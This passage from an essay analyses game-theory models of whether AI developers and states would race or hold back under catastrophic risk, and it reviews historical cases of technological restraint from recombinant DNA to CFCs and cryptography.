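To see when they would stop, we can go back to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a side got 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for continuing alone, 2 if both continued and 1 for holding back alone. Now suppose that if anybody continues, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that gives both sides −10. Continuing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6. The other payoffs change in the same way:

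| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −0.1, 2.6 |
| **A continues** | 2.6, −0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, as in Grace's game about building a weapon, so this is a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria. With these payoffs, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in 14, or about 7%.

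*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general version of this threshold. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from doom, both measured against a world where nobody builds. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Katzke and Futerman also concluded that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma.

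This formula does not include the harm of losing to a rival, so a government's fear of coming second, however strong, cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear does affect how much trust the government needs before it will hold back.

In the table above, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 69% likely to do the same. The confidence it needs falls quickly as the danger rises:

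| Chance of catastrophe if anyone continues | Payoff for continuing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 31% |
| 50% | −3 | 8% |

A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that winning may be worth much more to the people who decide. Someone who expects to die of old age without superintelligence, and to live almost forever with it, might think winning is about as good as doom is bad, which would put the threshold at 50%. That seems a fair point about some company leaders, though a government seems less likely to reason this way.

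If joining the race changes only who wins, A does better to continue whenever B does, however high the risk short of certainty, because B's project already puts A in danger. Joining may also make the race more dangerous. Suppose one racer still brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the haste of a two-sided race raises it above 17.5%. A would then do better to hold back even while B continued.

### Four possible worlds

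Roussel and colleagues allow for this extra danger in a contest between two states, each of which either pauses or races. Four quantities determine what happens:

- The capability gap is how far the front-runner is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is measured against a safe win, which counts as 1.
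- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, which makes a lead less decisive.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses and then wins does so safely, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction was often around 5%, but 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something nearly as bad. The 15% figure is a reasonable compromise, but it is a judgement.

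They find four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, both a mutual race and a mutual pause are stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake.

For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds for the cost of losing control:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Only racing is stable below | Only pausing is stable above |
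|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a race is certain if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the result depends on trust. Uncertainty helps restraint because it makes cutting corners less effective. A state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82% of the time in the first row, but only 68% in the second.

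A clear lead also makes restraint easier. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and the other values are those of the first row. If the harm from losing control is between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard races while the leader pauses. Above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. For equal rivals, that threshold is 8.9. By this reasoning, restraint is hardest for evenly matched rivals, like the leading American companies.

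These thresholds are low partly because, after a mutual pause, one of the two states still builds superintelligence safely, so two equal states each keep an even chance of winning. In a halt nobody wins, so each state gives up more by holding back. At a 15% risk, mutual restraint is stable under the LessWrong formula only if doom is at least about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 here. The paper makes a better case for a pause that ends in a careful launch than for an indefinite halt.

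### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much grimmer conclusion. Two players could each deploy a powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. A made-up example shows how the argument works. Suppose deploying costs 1, the AI works as intended 80% of the time, and a failure costs each player 20. If the AI is worth 5, the player who deploys first can expect

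0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.

A player who lets the rival go first has an expected payoff of −0.2 × 20 = −4. Deploying is therefore better, even though it loses 1 on average. The expected loss from catastrophe is 4 in both cases, so making the catastrophe worse does not deter anyone.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. A more harmful failure widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss. If each player lost 100 instead of 20 in a failure, the region would run from 1.25 to 26.25.

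The result gets worse if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes its own AI would work 80% of the time and the rival's only 60%. The player would then deploy even if the AI were worth nothing, because deploying gives it a payoff of −5 and letting the rival go first gives it −8. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It can give the people most worried about catastrophe the strongest reason to hurry. As examples, Tan points to Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have all justified building AI partly by saying that others would do it less well.

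The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. If nobody deploys, both players get 0, which is better than −1, so a player sure that its rival would wait should wait too. The suicide region is the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma, as it looks to a player who no longer expects both sides to wait.

Tan states this assumption openly. The model begins when the race is already under way, and Tan contrasts it with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the policy research organisation RAND. In the RAND model, two countries choose whether to accelerate before a race has started, and cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of getting it first. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether competitors can call off a race once it has begun. Tan assumes they can't, with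 little argument, although a company can stop training a model at any time before deploying it.

Tan also suggests remedies, including sharing the prize. In the first example, the suicide region disappears if the player who comes second receives four-ninths of the AI's value. The players would then deploy only when they expected to gain.

### What repetition adds

Dasdan (2026) states in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that if any number of players play a game once and face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the only equilibrium, although all of them would prefer universal restraint. If the players are identical, no other payoffs produce this result.

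We can therefore conclude little about AI from the theorem until somebody shows that AI has those payoffs. Dasdan accepts this and makes the claim about AI conditional on its having those payoffs. Earlier versions of the paper also concluded that the race would persist over time, but the November 2026 version treats that only as a hypothesis.

It also works out when rivals who meet repeatedly can keep up restraint by threatening to race forever if they catch anyone cheating. In Dasdan's notation, restraint lasts if

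(1 − δ) × G ≤ δ × ψ × v.

Here G is what a player gains by cheating once, and v is how much better mutual restraint is per round than a mutual race. ψ is the chance of catching a cheat, and δ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. In the original prisoner's dilemma, G and v are both 1. If rivals always catch a cheat, restraint lasts when the next round counts at least half as much as this one. If they catch a cheat only a quarter of the time, the next round must count at least 80% as much.

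Restraint is possible even in a true prisoner's dilemma, provided that there is a next round. With superintelligence there might not be one, because a winner might end the contest for good. If each round has a 30% chance of being the last, the discount factor δ can be no higher than 0.7, and rivals would have to catch cheats at least 43% of the time. The condition also assumes that rivals never mistake compliance for cheating, which would start a race by mistake.

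Some evidence suggests that people play this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's previous ones. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, much as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world. An experimental game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that some people race because of their position, not because they like risk.

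### Pacing against a moving safety threshold

The models so far mostly offer a choice between two actions. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms choose their speed at every moment, which is closer to what Amodei means by pacing.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger lasts as long as the most capable system is above the threshold, even if both firms have stopped.

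A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, meaning they keep exactly to the threshold, their profits grow at g × (α − β), with no risk.

**Comparing the two for both firms together.** Suppose the firms discount future profits at r = 0.10 a year, α − β is 0.06 and g is 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, and counting a firm's current yearly profit as 1, each firm's future is worth:

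- pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.10 − 0.03) = 14.3
- racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.04 + λ)

Both firms do better by pacing once the hazard exceeds 3% a year. With no hazard, racing is worth 25 and pacing makes no sense. At 3%, racing is worth 14.3, the same as pacing, and at 5% it is worth only 11.1.

**What each firm would choose.** Firms may keep racing when the hazard is above 3%, because each firm's best choice depends on what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), which equals the 3% of the joint comparison. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 5% if α is 0.10 and β is 0.04. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria.

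| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Yes | No |
| 3% to 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff matches the joint comparison because each firm can see what the other is doing and respond at once. If one firm breaks away, the other races after it, so the first gains almost no lead and ends up in a mutual race. The prisoner's dilemma payoff of 4, for continuing while the rival holds back, disappears immediately. Pacing therefore survives if it has a higher payoff than a mutual race, and not otherwise, because a firm that races at full speed always gets at least its payoff from a mutual race.

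The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm that is ahead of a rival who will never slow down. If the leader keeps to the threshold for a short time, it avoids the hazard for that time but gives up some capability, and so loses profits at the rate (1 − g)α. Above the cutoff, which is 5% in the example, the safety is worth more than the profits. When two firms are exactly level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. But racing at all times is still not an equilibrium above the cutoff, because an equilibrium here must be each firm's best plan from every position, including one where it leads.

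In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing but can still get stuck in a race. The size of this region depends on how much a rival's progress hurts a firm. If α were 0.20 and β were 0.14, the difference would still be 0.06, so pacing would still become possible at 3%, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 10%.

If faster safety research raised g from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs in the first example would fall from 3% and 5% to 1.2% and 2%. Firms give up less by pacing when the threshold rises quickly, so they accept it at lower levels of danger. Governments therefore have a reason to fund safety research even if they also want a slowdown. However, Fudenberg and Koh caution that if the hazard grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can develop.

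If the firms are already above the threshold when they consider slowing down, they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and the danger continues while they wait. With a hazard of 5% and the values above, two evenly matched firms would wait only if safety would catch up in less than about 3.6 years. Otherwise they would do better to keep racing and accept the risk. This is worrying because nobody knows where the threshold is, and firms that delay restraint for long enough may lose their reason to adopt it.

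### Secrecy and trust

The analysis so far has assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, laboratories use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which a new system is hidden and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm can use this lag to race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot erase.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing still fails. If the hazard is always above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same values of r and g, a constant hazard gives these limits:

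| Yearly hazard | Longest lag if α = 0.10 and β = 0.04 | Longest lag if α = 0.20 and β = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 9 months | 2.4 months |
| 3.5% | 4 years | 1 year |
| 4% | 9.3 years | 2.1 years |

A lag of a few months would therefore make pacing fail only if the hazard were barely large enough to justify it, or if a rival's progress did a great deal of harm. This is encouraging, but it assumes that a firm knows the hazard well enough to tell 3.1% from 4%. Outside evaluators who could see internal models would shorten the lag.

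An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines trust more directly. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again but keeps the profits from what it has already built. Of these models, this one most closely resembles a halt. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology never passes a definite point. The last firm still developing would want to stop there, so each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too.

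If the news travels too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and it leads to certain disaster. A firm may also fear that its rival is irrational and will never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh study this fear in a case where two rational firms would both prefer to stop at once. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

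Faster monitoring does not always help in this model. At moderate levels of trust, it reduces what a firm loses by waiting until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves this problem because a firm that stops first is then exposed only briefly.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of rivals increases the danger because each team chooses its level of safety only once. The leader can use what it knows about the runner-up's capability only to judge how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, firms keep responding to each other, so a firm that can detect a rival's cheating can make it unprofitable. This second model is probably the better guide during most of a race, since laboratories can respond to each other's releases, though Armstrong and colleagues' model may be more relevant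 near the end, when there might be no time to respond.

### More than two rivals

Most of these models have two players, but several companies are close to the frontier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets the number of companies vary. They share the risk of catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize, and each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

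| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, so the table is useful for its comparisons rather than its absolute values. The common rule is the pace that would be best for the laboratories themselves, without counting the effects on anyone else, so restraint here does not require altruism.

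Gan also calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a laboratory to accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points. One of three racing laboratories requires 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 comes from its own impatience, 0.5 from counting only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 from the chance of taking the prize from a competitor. With four laboratories, the total rises to 10.6 points.

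If only one laboratory slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the world gets much less than the full benefit. This supports the objection to unilateral restraint, but the laboratories would rather all be bound by a rule than race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also finds that splitting an industry into more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. This resembles Tan's suicide region, but here the number of competitors helps create it.

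The gap between what is safe and what is advantageous can be just as wide for countries. In one version of the two-country model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race. A 12-month pause by one country cuts it to 29%, and a pause by both cuts it only slightly further, to 27%. But a country that pauses alone loses ground, so neither may be willing to do so. An agreement mainly lets both keep their relative positions. A mutual pause of 36 months would lower the risk to 2.3%.

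### Where the models agree, and what they leave out

Every model that varies the size of the prize for coming first finds that a smaller prize makes restraint easier. Enmity, the winner's advantage and Tan's prize-sharing are different ways of describing the size of that prize. It therefore matters a great deal whether winning would be decisive, which is doubtful. Governments could also weaken a race without stopping anyone, for example by promising to share the benefits of AI.

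Another result common to the models is that premise 3 is not true of every race. It holds when competitors think the danger is small compared with the prize. When they think the danger is large, many of the models have a range in which both racing and restraint are stable. Someone who says that rivals cannot stop may therefore be describing one equilibrium correctly while overlooking another that all of them would prefer. To reach it, each rival needs a reason to expect that the others will also choose restraint.

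Mutual restraint is harder when rivals disagree about the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, and most of the other models make a similar assumption. In the earlier table, the game changed at a 7% chance of catastrophe. Suppose A believes the chance is 20% and B believes it is 2%. By B's estimate, continuing alone is worth 3.72, compared with 3 for mutual restraint, so B continues whatever A does. A knows this and continues too. Restraint therefore depends on the most optimistic competitor, however many there are. Convincing that competitor of the danger may do more good than alarming the others further.

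Each player in these models is also a single decision-maker, whereas real states have elections and real companies have investors. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party is playing a separate game to stay in power, on a four-year cycle. A leader who cares little about what happens after the next election will discount the future heavily. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, heavier discounting makes pacing harder to sustain if the hazard grows as capability moves further above the threshold. But if most voters want a slowdown, an election could put restraint in a leader's interest even when the country would lose its lead. None of the models includes these electoral incentives.

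Finally, competitors act on the danger they perceive. If both sides believe the chance of catastrophe is 2%, they race, even if the true chance is 20%. If both believe it is 20% when it is really zero, they may hold back and lose the benefits of a safe technology. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments later set up. These are good evidence that people are more worried, but weaker evidence that any government now thinks losing control would be bad enough to justify giving up a lead, since holding a summit or setting up an institute is a much smaller sacrifice.

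## How often has restraint held in the past?

In a model, rivals hold back when the danger seems large relative to the prize. Real states, companies and scientists have faced similar choices many times since 1945, and their decisions are a rough check on the claim that people build whatever they can.

A single permanent exception would refute the strict claim that technological development cannot be halted. The technological completion conjecture is a looser version that nothing could refute, because somebody might still build the technology in a thousand years. The version that matters for policy is narrower: when several actors can build something and each would gain a lot from it, restraint breaks down too soon to be worth much. To test that, we need to know what each actor gave up as well as how long the restraint lasted.

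| Case | Who could have built it | What they stood to gain | How a breach would show | How long restraint held | What ended it or kept it going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | Discoveries, and later an industry | Published papers, talk among colleagues | About seven months | Scientists replaced it with safety rules |
| Biological weapons | Any state with a modern microbiology industry | A cheap weapon of doubtful military use | Accidents and defectors, since the treaty has no inspectors | The Soviet Union never complied; most members seem to have | Low military value, taboo |
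| Nuclear weapons | A few dozen industrial states | Security against invasion, prestige | Fallout, earthquake sensors, inspections | Nine states have them after 80 years | Alliances, political pressure, scarce materials |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Many fertility clinics and laboratories | Little, for most parents | A birth, if somebody reports it | Cloning since 1997; editing until 2018 | Bans, stigma and weak demand; one scientist broke ranks on editing |
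| CFCs | Chemical companies in many countries | An established market worth billions | Air samples | Since 1987, with one large known breach | Substitutes, trade penalties, aid |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Prestige, perhaps some useful tools | Papers and grant applications | Since December 2024 | Too early to tell |

### Scientists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His colleagues were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer the kinds of experiment the group thought most dangerous. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the splicing method and had as much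 to gain from using it as anybody.

As far as anyone knows, everybody complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that got stricter as the estimated risk rose. The moratorium was therefore conditional, and it ended when the scientists thought they had met the condition.

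Rival scientists cooperated in the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but they gave up little. The pause lasted a few months, and the field was small, with most of its researchers dependent on the same public funders. The rules came under more strain once there was money in the field. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were competing with a Harvard group to clone the gene for insulin, the race with the largest commercial prize. They used a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified, though no harm came of it.

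The scientists who warned about mirror life in December 2024 acted much earlier. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. In *Science*, 38 researchers asked colleagues not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell themselves.

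A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells in 2025. The difficulty since then has been deciding which related research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules may make long-lasting drugs, and a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists produce them, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

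Mirror life seems to be a promising case, since people gave up their own projects before any company depended on them. But the group that warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 said one was at least ten years away. Nobody would expect to see one in 2026 even without the warning, so the two years of restraint so far are almost no evidence that restraint will last.

### Treaties against weapons

The pessimists' best example of failed restraint is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, but it expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency, ran much of the work, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

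The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who also defected, said Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Restraint failed in this trust dilemma because the Soviet Union had no way to check that the United States really had stopped, and was little inclined to believe it.

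The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the argument for racing less than it first appears to. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union continued its own in secret for two decades, but did not overtake the United States in any way that mattered. The Americans still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons are hard to aim and slow to act. If a technology offers only a small advantage, a rival's cheating is worrying but may not be decisive. That would give little reassurance to a state that expected superintelligence to bring dominance.

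Nuclear weapons offered much larger gains, yet fewer countries acquired them than forecast. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. By the end of that decade there were seven: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Pakistan and North Korea came later. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. About 30 states have considered acquiring nuclear weapons, and roughly two-thirds of them never built any.

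Sandberg notes that governments could not keep basic nuclear knowledge secret, but they could restrict the materials and equipment, because making a bomb takes difficult engineering. Even so, Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than legal restrictions to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. Many of the states that held back, such as West Germany and Japan, also had an American promise of protection, which gave them much of the security a bomb would have.

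Nuclear non-proliferation restrained countries trying to catch up with the United States and the Soviet Union, but those two kept building, and by the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 warheads. This history is good evidence that leading powers can stop others from acquiring a technology, but not that they will stop each other.

Restraint in nuclear testing has a mixed record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had set off the largest bomb ever exploded. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them most easily. They kept to the treaty but continued testing underground. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

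Between 1998 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device, although the 1996 treaty banning all tests never came into force. Rivals who deeply distrusted each other refrained from testing for a long time. By then, though, the leading nuclear powers gave up fairly little by not testing. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and could use computer simulations to maintain its weapons, so a ban mostly preserved its advantage over countries with less test data.

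### Cloning and edited babies

In February 1997, scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many governments soon banned human reproductive cloning, and nearly 30 years later nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. The company Clonaid said in 2002 that it had produced one but never offered proof.

Rivals could clearly have tried to clone humans. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the remaining technical obstacles are probably not what stops people. Sandberg attributes the success of the bans simply to very low demand. Grace, by contrast, lists a related technology, the genetic modification of humans, as one that would make countries more competitive but that hardly any of them pursue, even without an explicit agreement. If she is right, this is an important counterexample to the argument about competition. But a government looking for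 an advantage has better ways to spend its money, because any competitive benefit would not come until the children grew up, at least 20 years later, and nobody yet knows how to edit embryos for traits such as intelligence.

Heritable editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants would inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Less than three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The breach became public only after the births, when a journalist found the trial in a public registry and broke the story just before He's announcement.

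The aftermath of He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment is more encouraging for supporters of bans. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. There was no rush of imitators, partly because the edited twins gave nobody an advantage that others had to match. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already screen their embryos instead. The restraint is now under some pressure. In May 2025 gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, and later that year an American start-up, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

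### When stopping pays for itself

Of the six cases, only chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a mature product that sold well when companies gave them up. Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world used them. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first called for halving production and later for ending it. Every country has now joined.

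The payoffs explain much of this success. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits to Americans, mainly from avoided skin cancers, would be about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and about $3.6 trillion if everyone acted. Even acting alone, the United States would gain about 65 times what it spent, so it did better by holding back whatever its rivals did. Premise 3 of the six-step argument was therefore false for the most important country.

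Other countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol, so members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poor ones to switch. Chemical companies were developing substitutes that they could hope to sell as CFCs left the market.

The treaty also survived cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Detection took about six years, which was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly.

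### Codes, then and now

Unlike producing plutonium, cryptography, the study of secret codes, needs little more than mathematics and a computer. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea behind public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had treated such knowledge as its own.

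In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the professional body hosting a conference where Hellman's group was to speak, warning that the body might be breaking the law on arms exports. Hellman presented the work on behalf of two students because a court case would have been harder on them, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). The conference passed without incident. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA's director at the time, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

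Other efforts were certainly official. The government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin and a cheap voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed his invention. After a public outcry, the government withdrew both orders within the year. Inman then sought a law like the one on atomic secrets, but an NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival".

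Under a voluntary scheme, cryptography researchers sent papers to the NSA before publication. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the researchers. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The scheme suited a field of a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other. It lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. In the 1990s the government tried export controls instead, but Sandberg notes that code was too portable for them to work well.

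The NSA had more success where it controlled something people needed. It influenced which research received public money, and it persuaded IBM to shorten the key in a national encryption standard from 64 bits to 56, which made the code easier to break. A government that cannot suppress an idea may still be able to affect how quickly people adopt it and in what form.

The restraint would have been a mistake. Inman later said foreign governments had adopted strong encryption much more slowly than the agency had feared. By 2014 he was worried about the theft of American secrets from poorly protected companies, and said that if he were in the same position again, he would want to know how soon those companies could get good encryption. Hellman also had regrets, more about his reasoning than about publishing. He thought he had followed his ego, and compared himself with the Manhattan Project scientists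 who kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat, when their original reason for building it was gone.

The dispute returned in December 2026, when the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had also reported unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent, and that officials feared China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The NSA then disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

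In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses.

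So the companies limited what they disclosed and said nothing about doing less research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had defended that distinction in *Fortune* the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing discovery itself. People come to trust a code because experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is still good.

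The argument is a good one, at least for codes, because a weakness in a code exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and finding it early gives defenders time to move to a better one. But a dangerous AI system does not exist until somebody builds it, so Goldwasser's point about containment applies to AI research more easily than the point about defence does.

Secrecy can itself alert rivals. Grace mentions the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped arrange for scientists to withhold papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that such papers had stopped appearing, guessed the reason, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. The companies' statement may alert rivals in a similar way, since code-breakers have a much better reason to search for a weakness once they know it exists.

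### How much did anyone give up?

In most of these cases, it is unclear how strongly anyone was tempted. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has looked for cases of strong temptation in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. These are cases where actors could have expected substantial value from a technology but declined it because of harm that would not directly affect them.

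The group has investigated three such cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for each:

| Technology | Estimated value | Why people held back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and activists opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, accidents, costly regulation |
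| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but get little credit for benefits |

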